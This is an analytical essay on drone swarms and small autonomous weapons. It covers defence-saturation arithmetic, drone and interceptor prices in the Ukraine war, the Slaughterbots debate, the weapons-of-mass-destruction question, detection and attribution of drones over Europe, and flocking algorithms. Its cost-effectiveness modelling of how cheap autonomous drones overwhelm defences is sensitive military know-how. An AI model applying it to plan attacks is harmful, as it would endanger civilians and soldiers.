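A defence is saturated when more machines arrive than it can engage. Suppose a defence can engage 50 machines and stops 80% of those it engages. If 50 arrive, 10 get through. If 100 arrive, 60 get through, because the defence cannot engage the other 50. Doubling the attack multiplies the number that get through by six.

For $1 million, an attacker could buy one large machine or 400 small ones at $2,500 each. These prices are invented, but they are the right order of magnitude for a cruise missile and a well-equipped small drone. The last column gives the break-even point, which is how many times more damage the large machine must do than one small machine to be the better buy.

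| Machines the defence can engage | Large machines that get through | Small machines that get through | Break-even damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 360 | 1,800 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 240 | 1,200 |
| 400 or more | 0.2 | 80 | 400 |

With no defence, the break-even point is the ratio of the prices. A limited defence raises it to 1,800 because it stops most large machines but few of the small ones. A defence with enough shots for every machine brings it back down to 400.

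Whether a large machine can do 400 or 1,800 times as much damage as a small one depends on the target. By the cube-root rule, a 500 kg charge has about eight times the damage radius of a 1 kg charge and covers about 63 times the area. The small machines are therefore far more effective against trucks scattered across a field, even if the trucks are undefended. But 400 charges of 1 kg may do no damage to a thick concrete bunker, so the large machine is more effective there, whatever the defence.

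The model leaves out a good deal. A defence with 50 shots would fire more than one at a lone large machine. With two tries, its chance of missing falls from 20% to 4%, and the break-even point rises from 1,800 to 9,000. On the other hand, a large machine may be fast or armoured. If the defence has only one try and stops it half the time, the break-even point falls to 720. The model also counts every small machine that gets through as useful, although several may hit the same truck.

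*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) describes a simulated attack with much smaller numbers, in which four Israeli Harpys and four off-the-shelf drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences. About four of the eight would probably have hit the ship, though Kallenborn adds that available jamming equipment could cut the number of hits significantly. The Harpys are large by the 2 m limit, so this example isn't purely about small machines.

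### Defences that stop many at once

The arithmetic changes if a defence can disable everything in an area together. If it stops a fraction q of whatever arrives, the number that get through is

L = n × (1 − q)

This formula has no c, so an attacker cannot saturate the defence. With q at 90%, an attack by 400 machines gets 40 through and an attack by 800 gets 80 through. Adding machines still helps the attacker, but only in proportion to their cost. If the large machine has shielding, so that only the ordinary 80% defence works on it, the break-even ratio falls to 200. With q at 99%, the ratio falls to 20, and one large machine is the better buy for many targets.

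High-powered microwaves, which disrupt electronics, are the usual candidate for such a defence. The Blaze's *Killer drones have conquered the skies* reports that, according to US government auditors, the Army's microwave and laser weapons were still in testing. It also says that RAND, an American research institute, advised in 2025 against making such weapons a near-term investment priority in Ukraine. A laser would not solve the problem because, although its shots are cheap, it usually attacks one target at a time and can run out of time to hit them all.

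Jamming already works on many drones at once, without anyone having to aim at each one. It brought down 31% of the sorties flown by Jajcay's team. A drone that can finish its attack without a radio link escapes this defence, so the defender has to go back to shooting drones down one by one.

Suppose jamming stops 90% of piloted drones, and the survivors then face a defence with 50 shots. Of 400 small piloted drones, 40 survive the jamming and 8 get through. If the drones are autonomous, the jamming does nothing and 360 get through. For a single large machine, autonomy raises the expected number that get through from 0.02 to 0.2. Autonomy therefore adds 352 successful small machines or 0.18 of a large one, so it adds more harm to the small fleet unless a large machine does over 1,950 times as much damage as a small one. The claim about small machines needs autonomy to add more harm to them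 than to large ones. It does here, but because of their number, since autonomy would get just as many extra machines through if the 400 were cheap large ones.

### What drones and interceptors cost

President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most of these are probably small FPV drones. Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now in the army, expected Ukraine to make 8–9 million FPV drones in 2026 (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Neither figure is an audited count.

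Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) covers deliveries to the ministry, not total factory output. Those deliveries reached almost 3.7 times their earlier level, which is a rise of almost 270% rather than the 370% in the title. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) also gives a smaller figure from the ministry, whose contracts for FPV drones so far in 2026 were 54% above the total for all of 2025.

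Russia's largest attacks on Ukrainian cities use Shahed-type drones. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) counts about 2,800 launches in 2023 and over 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026. It puts Russian output at 5,800 a month, about 3,000 of them jet-powered. The 2026 launches average about 5,900 a month, so Russia seems to be firing the drones about as fast as it makes them.

The prices below come from Choussat for the FPV drone, Defence24 for the cheapest interceptors, *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"* for the Shahed and the Patriot missile, and *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026) for the rest. The last two sources are from the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua.

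| Machine or missile | Approximate unit price |
|---|---|
| FPV attack drone | $500 |
| Shahed-136 attack drone | $20,000–50,000 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000–2,500 |
| Griffen, an interceptor for jet-powered drones | under $10,000, according to an investor |
| Small anti-aircraft missile, in development | up to $20,000 |
| AIM-120 missile, 2022 price | $960,000 |
| Patriot interceptor missile | $4 million |

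A defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends at least 80 times what the attacker spent. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. A defender using $2,500 interceptors spends much less than the attacker, even if it takes three of them, at a total of $7,500, to bring down one Shahed.

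Interceptors are an affordable defence against the Shahed partly because it is large and fairly expensive. A $2,500 interceptor costs five times as much as a $500 FPV drone, so the defender spends more than the attacker on every exchange, even if it never misses. Against the smallest drones, the defender still needs something cheaper, such as nets, jamming or guns.

Each successful interception also costs more than the price of one interceptor. Delo.ua gives an example in which a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to destroy 100 jet-powered Shaheds, and spends another $400,000 on radar, crews and maintenance. Each success then costs $24,000, or $44,000 if the unit uses $20,000 missiles instead of drones. Both figures are in the same range as the price of an ordinary Shahed, so the defender loses most of its cost advantage.

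Speed also makes interception less likely. In late September 2026, Zoria reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine stopped 55% of jet drones. The Ukrainian General Staff's figures for October, which Delo.ua quotes, are 66% for jet-powered Shaheds and 89% for ordinary ones. If Russia launches both kinds in the proportions it makes them, about 1,300 of each month's 5,800 get through. In NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), Serhiy Rakhmanin, a Ukrainian member of parliament, says engineers can design interceptors to match the new drones, which fly at up to 650 km/h, but that making the interceptors cheaply in large numbers is a major hurdle.

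Total spending still seems to favour the defender. Delo.ua's *Збиття реактивних "Шахедів" може обходитися Україні майже в $1 млрд на рік* estimates that shooting down 32,000 jet drones in 2027 would cost $640–960 million in interceptors and missiles. Zoria reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions that year, a figure Zelensky attributed to captured documents. Ukraine's estimated cost is at most 8% of Russia's planned spending, but it excludes radar, crews, training and the damage done by drones that get through.

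### The "Slaughterbots" film

Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released the short film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017. In it, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that recognises a face, flies to the person's head and sets off a small charge. Unknown attackers then use the drones against university students and members of the US Congress. Russell says many of his colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. After the film's premiere at a UN meeting in Geneva, the Russian ambassador told him that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

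Paul Scharre replied the next month in an article that his think tank, CNAS, excerpts as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He calls the film effective propaganda but a poor argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his main objections. He accepts that the technology exists but says that the plot depends on four assumptions that are questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. The film's makers published an answer, which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length.

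The film's makers said the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6 m wingspan, was already in mass production, and they cited a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 small unarmed drones. They predicted that production would rise dramatically once one operator could launch thousands of drones. Production of small armed drones did rise dramatically, even though most drones still had a pilot. Ukraine alone now claims to make millions a year. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that commanders attribute up to 70–80% of casualties in the war in Ukraine to drones.

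The film's makers were right about the numbers, but Scharre had doubted that governments would build tiny drones to massacre people, and so far he has been right. Ukraine and Russia build theirs mainly to attack soldiers, vehicles and equipment, and an FPV drone is several times wider than the one in the film. Three years after the film, a commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* wrote that nobody seemed to be openly developing such drones, which suggested they were neither easy to make nor very useful. That argument is weaker now that armies have shown how useful slightly larger ones are. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre notes that the drones in Ukraine are mostly under remote control and don't cooperate, and says a change to swarm warfare could take several decades.

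Scharre argued that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and that chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. The film's makers replied that Britain had every reason to stop German bombers during the Blitz of 1940–41, but after nine months and 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective, worse than at the start. Ukraine's experience is much closer to Scharre's prediction. According to Defence24, a Ukrainian state agency began a competition for interceptor drones in April 2024. Delo.ua reports that by December 2025 the armed forces were receiving nearly 950 interceptors a day. The 89% success rate against ordinary Shaheds is about sixty times the Blitz figure.

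That success is against drones with 2.5 m wingspans that fly long distances through monitored airspace. The casualty figures show that soldiers near the front have no comparable protection from small drones. Chicken wire can protect a window or a trench, but people have to leave cover. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also runs a company developing cheap autonomous drones, calls defence a hard research problem and urges governments to fund the research before they need it. Scharre was right that defenders would respond, but the film's makers still have the better argument about the smallest machines.

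The dispute over terrorists is partly about which weapons they could get. Scharre thinks governments can keep advanced military weapons from them, but says nobody can stop them turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. The film's makers reply that mass-produced autonomous drones would probably cost less than an AK-47 each, and that Islamic State's reported 2015 budget of $2 billion could have bought millions. At $500 each it would have bought 4 million, but only if the group had spent the whole year's budget on them and found a seller. Russell adds that 75 million Kalashnikovs are in private hands, so nobody should expect only disciplined armies to have drones.

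Kallenborn gives some reasons for doubt in the same podcast. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had perhaps a billion dollars and still failed to make working biological weapons. One member fell into a vat of what the group thought was botulinum toxin and came out unharmed. Russell answers that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already sell autonomous drones. Legal trade in combat drones is growing. UA.News reports that Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones in July 2026, for the US Army.

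Terrorists have already used drones in small numbers. Kallenborn's 2020 study records over 100 drone attacks by Islamic State in one month during the battle of Mosul, and an attack by 13 home-made drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Russia said it had stopped all 13. States have carried out the very large attacks since 2022, as well as the truck-launched attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, although its planners smuggled the drones close to their targets. Drones are now cheap and plentiful enough for the film's plot, but no terrorist group is known to have organised anything on its scale, so events have not yet settled the argument.

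### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Russell calls large numbers of autonomous weapons "weapons of mass destruction", and Kallenborn examines whether they qualify. Treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and orbit without fully defining the term, so the bans could cover armed swarms if the label applied. The label also affects public opinion. In a 2012 poll, 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63% would have favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

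The US government alone has used at least 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction". Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical. A list is easy to apply but gives no basis for adding new weapons. Other definitions use the amount of harm, but that would also include a hijacked airliner. Kallenborn asks why people treat these weapons as special and finds three reasons: they can kill very large numbers of people, they raise moral objections because they can't spare civilians, and they harm people by unusual means such as disease or radiation.

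Kallenborn argues that swarms meet the first test because an attacker can add enough drones to pass any threshold. A fully autonomous swarm also meets the second test for now, since current software can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but a swarm whose targets people choose does not. All swarms fail the third because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. He concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that other swarms are not.

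The first of Kallenborn's three tests is too easy to pass. Ten thousand artillery guns would also exceed any threshold, yet artillery isn't considered a weapon of mass destruction. Russell has a better reason for singling out autonomous weapons, which is that they don't need the tens of thousands of people it takes to operate ten thousand guns. None of Kallenborn's tests covers this difference in who could carry out a massacre.

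The second test conflicts with Russell's account. Kallenborn counts autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they can't discriminate between targets, whereas Russell fears that someone might program a swarm to kill only the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or only the members of one ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. Better recognition software would weaken Kallenborn's case for the label and make Russell's fear more realistic. Kallenborn also recognises the danger of genocide, so the two disagree less about the threat than about why swarms count as weapons of mass destruction.

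Kallenborn himself expects swarms to be a poor deterrent, because a threat must be reliable and there are many ways to stop a drone. In 2020 he cited a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market, while nothing comparable exists against a nuclear explosion. Some officials resist the label for legal reasons or reserve it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kallenborn acknowledges in the podcast that politicians have sometimes abused the term.

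It is also unclear when a group of drones would count as a weapon of mass destruction. Thirteen home-made drones would not and a million autonomous ones might, but Russell points out that an attack could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. A limit on the size of each drone wouldn't settle the question, because Kallenborn's example of a swarm that passes any threshold is 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles, and those drones would have to be large. One policy Kallenborn proposes could work without the label. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and governments could accept the same duty for armed autonomous drones.

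## Detecting, counting and tracing small machines

The saturation calculations assume that the defender sees every machine that arrives. But small machines may be hard to spot in flight, and it may be hard to find out beforehand how many somebody owns or to prove afterwards who sent them. These problems have different causes, and only some relate to size.

### How far away radar can see a small aircraft

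A radar sends out a radio pulse and picks up the echo. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target, so its strength falls with the square of the distance, and the echo weakens in the same way on its way back. The strength of the returning echo is therefore

P = K × σ / R⁴

where R is the distance, K depends on the radar, and σ is the target's radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would send back the same echo. The radar needs some minimum echo to notice anything, so its greatest range is

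R_max = k × σ^(1/4)

where k again depends on the radar. Suppose a large aircraft has a cross-section of 100 m² and a small drone 0.01 m², which is 10,000 times less. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so a radar that detects the large aircraft at 200 km detects the drone at 20 km. To see the drone at 200 km, the radar would need 10,000 times the power. Size isn't the only thing that matters here, because a stealth bomber also has a small cross-section, but its builders pay a fortune for what a small drone gets free.

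The large aircraft, flying at 250 m/s, covers its 200 km in 800 seconds, while the drone, at 20 m/s, takes 1,000 seconds to cover its 20 km. On these figures, the defender gets slightly more warning of the drone.

This assumes that nothing blocks the view. If both aircraft fly 50 m above flat ground, the curve of the Earth hides them from a radar on a 10 m mast until they are about 42 km away. That cuts the warning of the large aircraft to about 170 seconds. The warning of the drone stays at 1,000 seconds, because the radar can't detect it beyond 20 km anyway. But on real ground, hills, trees and buildings can also hide the drone, and if it first appears 2 km away, the defender has 100 seconds. A large aircraft that appeared at 2 km would leave only 8 seconds, but few pilots fly a jet that low for long, whereas quadcopters routinely fly that low.

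Radar also picks up echoes from the ground, waves and vehicles, which engineers call clutter. They usually filter out slow objects, which they identify by how much movement shifts the echo's frequency. A jet at 250 m/s stands out, but a drone at 20 m/s moves at the speed of a car or a fast bird, and when it hovers, only its rotors move. A large bird can also have a similar radar cross-section. The low speed that gave the defender 1,000 seconds therefore makes the filter more likely to remove the drone, and setting the filter to keep drones means it will also keep birds such as gulls.

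*Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, explains that Europe built its radars for fast, high-flying aircraft that identify themselves electronically. It compares the difficulty of detecting drones to a long-running debate over how to make gliders visible to air traffic control. A glider's wingspan is usually 15 m or more, so part of the problem comes from flying slowly and without an identifying signal, not from being small.

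Defenders can add other sensors. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), the Danish defence command's summary of how it handled a wave of drone alarms, describes plans for a network of microphones, cameras and radio receivers. The receivers can pick up the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but an autonomous drone may not need one. A large autonomous aircraft can also fly without transmitting, but radar can still detect it from far away because of its size. Intelligence therefore helps a small machine avoid detection more than it helps a large one.

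Such a network has to be dense. A radar with a range of 200 km covers about 125,000 square kilometres, nearly three times the area of Denmark. Covering Denmark would take at least 34 radars with a range of 20 km, or at least 3,400 sensors with a range of 2 km. That would be expensive but possible, and protecting a single airport takes far fewer. Large and small machines therefore differ only in degree in how hard they are to detect.

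### Why most alarms are false

A defender also has to decide which alarms to believe. Suppose D drones and B harmless objects, such as birds and ordinary aircraft, come into view in a month. If the system flags a fraction d of the drones and a fraction f of the harmless objects, the share of alarms that are real is

d × D / (d × D + f × B)

The table uses invented figures for an airport with 30,000 harmless objects a month. Each sensor catches 90% of drones.

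| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 drones; sensor wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects | 2.7 | 300 | 0.9% |
| 3 drones; sensor wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| 3 drones; two 1% sensors must agree | 2.4 | 3 | 45% |
| 300 drones; one 1% sensor | 270 | 300 | 47% |

A sensor that correctly classifies 99% of harmless objects still produces more than a hundred false alarms for every real one, because real drones are rare. Requiring two sensors to agree helps a great deal, but only if they make different mistakes. A bird that looks like a drone on radar may also look like one on camera. The last row shows why the same equipment is much more useful in a war. False alarms are less of a problem with large aircraft because few harmless objects resemble a bomber.

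The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) summarises a review by the Dutch newspaper Trouw of about 60 sightings in 11 countries between August and November 2025. Four involved confirmed Russian drones, all in Poland, Romania or Moldova. Three others were hobby or tourist drones, and 11 were not drones. Trouw could not verify the origin of about 40. In late 2024, American investigators reviewed more than 5,000 reports from New Jersey and found mainly ordinary aircraft, lawful drones and objects in the night sky, according to Shore News Network's *Details of New Jersey's 2024 Drone Outbreak Still Remain Largely Unexplained* (2026).

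Trained observers also struggle to identify drones. Danish military units sent in nearly 200 reports between 22 September and 6 October 2025. The Danish defence command (Forsvarskommandoen) concludes that drones were present in several cases but very probably not in all, and that one object could have been a glider. At the Borris training area, a flight-tracking service suggested that one object was an airliner at 2,800 m. Ten minutes later, several soldiers saw an object they estimated to be at 150–200 m and fired 43 shots at it. The defence command found no known flight that could explain the second sighting.

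Edwards and colleagues answer that when detection is poor, real intrusions will also go unconfirmed. They are right, but poor detection also makes a long list of unconfirmed sightings weak evidence of intrusions. They also suggest that the confusion fits a Russian plan to hide real flights among false ones, but public nervousness alone would cause just as much confusion. Their better evidence is that the sightings cluster near coasts with Russian-linked shipping and around sensitive sites, although people also watch the sky more carefully at airports and bases.

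Rising totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Drohnenalarm am Flughafen München* (2026) gives 92 drone disruptions at German airports in 2020, 227 in 2025 and 330 in the first nine months of 2026. Kyiv Independent's *UK military sites see near-daily drone incidents in 2026* (2026) reports about 340 incidents at or near British military sites in eight months, compared with 250 in all of 2025. Drone flights may well have increased, but people are also watching for them more closely. The Danish forces sent out extra soldiers to watch, and reports rose over the same period. The forces also had no record of how many drones normally flew over their bases.

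Drones don't need to be intelligent to disrupt air traffic, and a false alarm can cost as much as a real one. On 30 May 2026, Munich Airport closed for an hour and diverted about 20 flights after two pilots reported a drone. Police searched with a helicopter and found nothing, according to ZDFheute's *München*. dpa's *Gefahr für Luftverkehr* (2026) reports a German Aerospace Center estimate that drone alarms cost aviation €60 million in 2025, or up to €160 million with knock-on delays and cancellations.

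### Counting what somebody owns

Large military machines are fairly easy to count. A bomber needs a big factory and a long runway, and satellites can photograph all three. This is partly why arms treaties have been able to limit the number of such machines.

A small drone can use consumer electronics. Altmann and Suter describe processor boards that weigh about 2 g and are sold cheaply to hobbyists, along with cameras and navigation receivers that became tiny because of smartphones. Motion sensors are a partial exception. One for a phone costs a few euros, but one accurate enough for a missile costs around $2,000, so a government might notice somebody buying thousands of the better kind. Altmann and Suter cautiously expect the smaller sensors to become as accurate eventually.

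The same percentage error in counting also matters more when the numbers are large. An inspector who misses 1% of 100 bombers misses one, but if Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, as Zelensky said, missing 1% of them means missing 100,000. Most of these drones would do far less damage than a bomber, but 100,000 is ten times the number in the $5 million fleet considered earlier.

Cheap large machines can also be hard to count. Outsiders can estimate how many Shaheds Russia makes partly because Russia launches them almost as fast as it builds them, and Ukraine counts the launches. If a country saved its drones for one surprise attack, there would be no launches to count. Hiding 10,000 Shaheds would still take a lot of warehouse space, whereas 10,000 quadcopters the size of a Crazyflie would fit in a large van. Using civilian parts also makes a stockpile easier to build without attracting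 attention.

Autonomy also makes counting harder. Training pilots takes time and leaves traces, so a government could judge the threat from piloted drones partly by estimating how many pilots a group has. If the drones fly themselves, the government has to count the drones. It can't learn much about their intelligence by looking at them, because a software update doesn't change their appearance. The same is true of large aircraft, but counting those at least shows that only a small number can attack. Kallenborn thinks that off-the-shelf drones are easy to use in large numbers, but that making them communicate and adapt to each other is a serious technical challenge, especially for groups without state support.

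### Electronic identification

Civil aviation depends on aircraft identifying themselves, and regulators have tried to extend this to drones. In the United States, most drones that require registration must broadcast their identity and position by radio, under a rule called Remote ID.

Many drones do not broadcast the identification signals that US rules require. DroneLife (2025) describes a study for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, in which barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. Receivers picked up the signals reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten miles. Rupprecht Law, an American law firm, counted registered aircraft from four makers and judged about 62% non-compliant. The four makers are not a representative sample of all drones, but both counts suggest that non-compliance is widespread.

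An attacker would turn off the drone's Remote ID broadcast, so the system can only help by ruling out innocent drones, and its usefulness depends on how many lawful operators comply. Suppose 100 drones are flying near a stadium and one is hostile and silent. If half of the other 99 are broadcasting, about 50 drones are silent, and a guard who stops a silent one at random has a 2% chance of finding the attacker's. If 99% of the lawful drones are broadcasting, only about two drones are silent and the chance is 50%.

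A networked version that sent each drone's position over a mobile connection could solve the range problem. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the FAA expects industry to develop one, but that a group representing commercial drone companies sees little willingness to do so. Radar can usually find a large aircraft that has stopped identifying itself, but there is no equally good backup for a small drone. Low compliance therefore matters more for small drones, although their size doesn't cause it.

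### Who sent the drones over Europe?

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for about four hours after people reported objects in its airspace. The Danish prime minister called that month's incidents the most serious hybrid attacks on the country's critical infrastructure so far. Police investigated for nine months and closed the case without a suspect, unable to confirm or rule out that there had been drones (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, 2026). They were left with witness statements and a few unexplained radar echoes (Omni, *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade*, 2026). None of the eight Danish police districts that had finished their inquiries could establish that illegal drones had flown (B.T., *Medie*, 2026).

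The Danish armed forces were more confident that drones had flown over their bases, citing soldiers' reports and technical data. Troops jammed and shot at several of these objects but never recovered one. The chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, said he had no proof of who was responsible but thought people could work it out, according to EFE's *Un informe confirma la actividad de drones en Dinamarca en otoño pasado*. An opposition politician replied that the government had shown no documents to justify talk of a hybrid attack. Devdiscourse's *European Airports on High Alert Over Phantom Drone Sightings* (2025) reports that Norway also closed its inquiry into the sightings at Oslo's airport for lack of evidence.

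Edwards and colleagues divide attribution into three questions: who made the drone, who launched it, and whether the Kremlin was directing a campaign. Wreckage often shows who made it. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) reports that Romania has recorded 33 airspace violations by Russian drones since 2022 and recovered drones or fragments at about 50 places. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that four armed drones found in Finland in March and April 2026 came from Ukraine, which apologised.

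Investigators can know who made a drone without knowing the person who launched it. UA.News' *Poland closes Russian drone incursion investigation* describes an incursion into Poland by more than 30 Russian Gerbera-type drones in September 2025. Some of the downed drones contained Polish SIM cards, but prosecutors closed the case because they couldn't identify anyone personally responsible.

Police sometimes catch drone operators. Gendarmes in Paris detained two Russians on the grounds of Les Invalides, which houses French security agencies, after a surveillance system detected their drone. France fined and deported them, but The Insider's *France deports two Russians for flying drone over Les Invalides* reports no evidence that they worked for Russian intelligence.

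As of July 2026, according to Edwards and colleagues, no government had publicly blamed Russia for a drone sighting over Western or Northern Europe. The Swedish military had come close in February, when it judged that a drone near the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* was Russian and came from a Russian spy ship. In August, the German government held Russia responsible for a drone with explosives and a detonator that an airport worker had found at Leipzig/Halle. The drone lay near a Ukrainian transport aircraft, according to dpa's *Sprengstoff-Drohne am Flughafen* (2026). Süddeutsche Zeitung reports that investigators are sure they have identified two suspects.

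Investigators made most progress when they had recovered a drone or caught an operator. Small size can make both harder, since a small drone is easier to lose and its operator needs no airfield. But the European cases are poor evidence about small machines. The Shahed counts as large here, as does the Gerbera, which has a similar wingspan, and Edwards and colleagues say witnesses in their main cases described drones bigger or more capable than ordinary consumer models. Investigators often fail because no crew is on board and many people could own a similar machine. Autonomy would make this worse by removing the operator who has to stay in contact, and nobody could question the drone either, as in Lem's story.

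The delay also affects the response. Forsvarskommandoen explains that only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, so the authorities need to know whose drone it is before they can tell whether the incident is a military matter or an ordinary crime.

### The June 2025 attack on Russian airfields

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from its border, with small drones hidden in trucks and launched close to the airfields. President Zelensky said Ukraine used 117 drones and the same number of operators. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Deschide.MD's *FSB susține că a dejucat un atac cu drone ucrainean* gives a lower American estimate of up to 20 hit and about ten destroyed. The American estimate is probably more accurate, since Ukraine had an obvious reason to exaggerate and wrecked bombers on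 open tarmac are visible in satellite photographs. By that estimate, Ukraine used about 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed.

People flew the drones remotely, although the SBU said software took over for some of them when they lost their signal. The attack is therefore good evidence of what small size and surprise can achieve with roughly one human pilot per drone, but much weaker evidence of what autonomy adds.

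Long-range radar was of little use because the drones took off so close to their targets. The drones were small enough for the planners to hide in trucks. The trucks were large, but nobody stopped them because they looked like ordinary traffic. The bombers, by contrast, were too big to hide, and their locations were well known.

Nobody had to trace the attack, because Ukraine claimed it at once. This fits Kallenborn's view that drone swarms are too conspicuous to appeal to attackers who want to stay hidden. Whoever left the Leipzig drone, however, evidently hoped to stay hidden. Russia's security service, the FSB, has since accused two men of collecting drones and explosives from hiding places and taking them to the Moscow region for operators in Ukraine to fly. UA.News' *Two men were detained in Moscow* notes that nobody has independently verified the accusation. If it is true, the FSB caught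 the men moving the drones but not the operators.

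## How small machines act together without a commander

Ukraine's attack on the Russian airfields used as many pilots as drones. In a swarm, each machine instead follows rules for responding to its neighbours, so the group can stay together and divide up work without anyone steering each member.

### Rules for flocking and for agreeing

In 1986 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds wrote a program that simulated flocks of birds, which he called "boids". Lawlor, in *Boids*, a university lecture, reduces it to three rules:

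- Separation: steer away from a neighbour that is too close.
- Alignment: adjust towards the average velocity of the neighbours.
- Cohesion: move towards the average position of the neighbours.

Each boid reacts only to those near it, but the flock moves as a single mass. One common way to write the rules for robot i, with position p_i and velocity v_i, is

separation = sum of (p_i − p_j) / |p_i − p_j|²

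alignment = (average of v_j) − v_i

cohesion = (average of p_j) − p_i

where j stands for each neighbour that the robot can sense. The robot multiplies the three results by weights a, b and c, which its designer chooses, and steers in the direction of the total.

Flocking keeps a group together, but the members may also have to agree on something, such as how high to fly. They can do this by averaging. In *Distributed Camouflage for Swarm Robotics and Smart Materials* (2017), robots use averaging to agree on which pattern of stripes surrounds them. In each round, every robot replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours'. The weight on the link between two robots is

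1 / (1 + the larger of their two numbers of neighbours)

and each robot gives the remaining weight to its own value.

Suppose four robots are in a line and each can hear only its neighbours. The end robots have one neighbour and the middle ones have two, so every link has a weight of 1/3. Three robots propose flying at 10 m and the fourth proposes 64 m.

| Round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Total |
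|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 64 | 94 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 28 | 46 | 94 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 28 | 40 | 94 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 28 | 36 | 94 |

Robot 4's proposal takes three rounds to affect robot 1. The four values always total 94 m because whatever one robot gains over a link, the other loses. As *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010) explains, any value the robots agree on must therefore be the average of their starting values, which is 23.5 m. After 15 rounds, all four are within 1 m of it, without any robot needing to know how many others there are.

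Robots in a long line take much longer to agree. At ten rounds a second, the four robots need 1.5 seconds. In a line of 100, a disagreement between the two ends fades about 660 times more slowly, so settling it would take roughly a quarter of an hour. If every robot could hear every other, one round would be enough, but 100 robots would then need 9,900 one-way links, compared with 12 for four robots.

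In *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025), four drones use this all-to-all arrangement to follow a human runner together. Larger groups usually pass messages from neighbour to neighbour over a mesh network. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article republished in The Straits Times, reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because these networks are hard to scale up.

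### What coordination adds to a salvo

The machines in a salvo may waste their attacks on targets that others have already hit. If n machines each pick one of m targets at random, and every attack succeeds, the average number of targets hit is

m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^n)

With 100 targets, 100 uncoordinated machines hit about 63, while a perfectly coordinated swarm hits all 100. That 58% gain is about the largest that coordination can give in this model. With 20 machines, an uncoordinated group hits 18 targets and a coordinated swarm hits 20. With 300, an uncoordinated group hits 95, so an attacker with plenty of cheap machines has little reason to coordinate them.

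This gain is small compared with the earlier 450-fold gain from no longer needing a pilot for each machine. Much of the fear about swarms is about large numbers of autonomous machines, whether or not they coordinate. But the model leaves out things that only a coordinated group can do, such as searching an area without overlap or sending a replacement when a member is lost.

### No single controller to disable

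If every machine depends on one control station, destroying the station stops them all. This doesn't work against a swarm whose members coordinate only with each other, or against a salvo of basic Shahed drones, which need no controller after launch. Machines therefore don't have to be small, or even coordinate, to operate without a controller.

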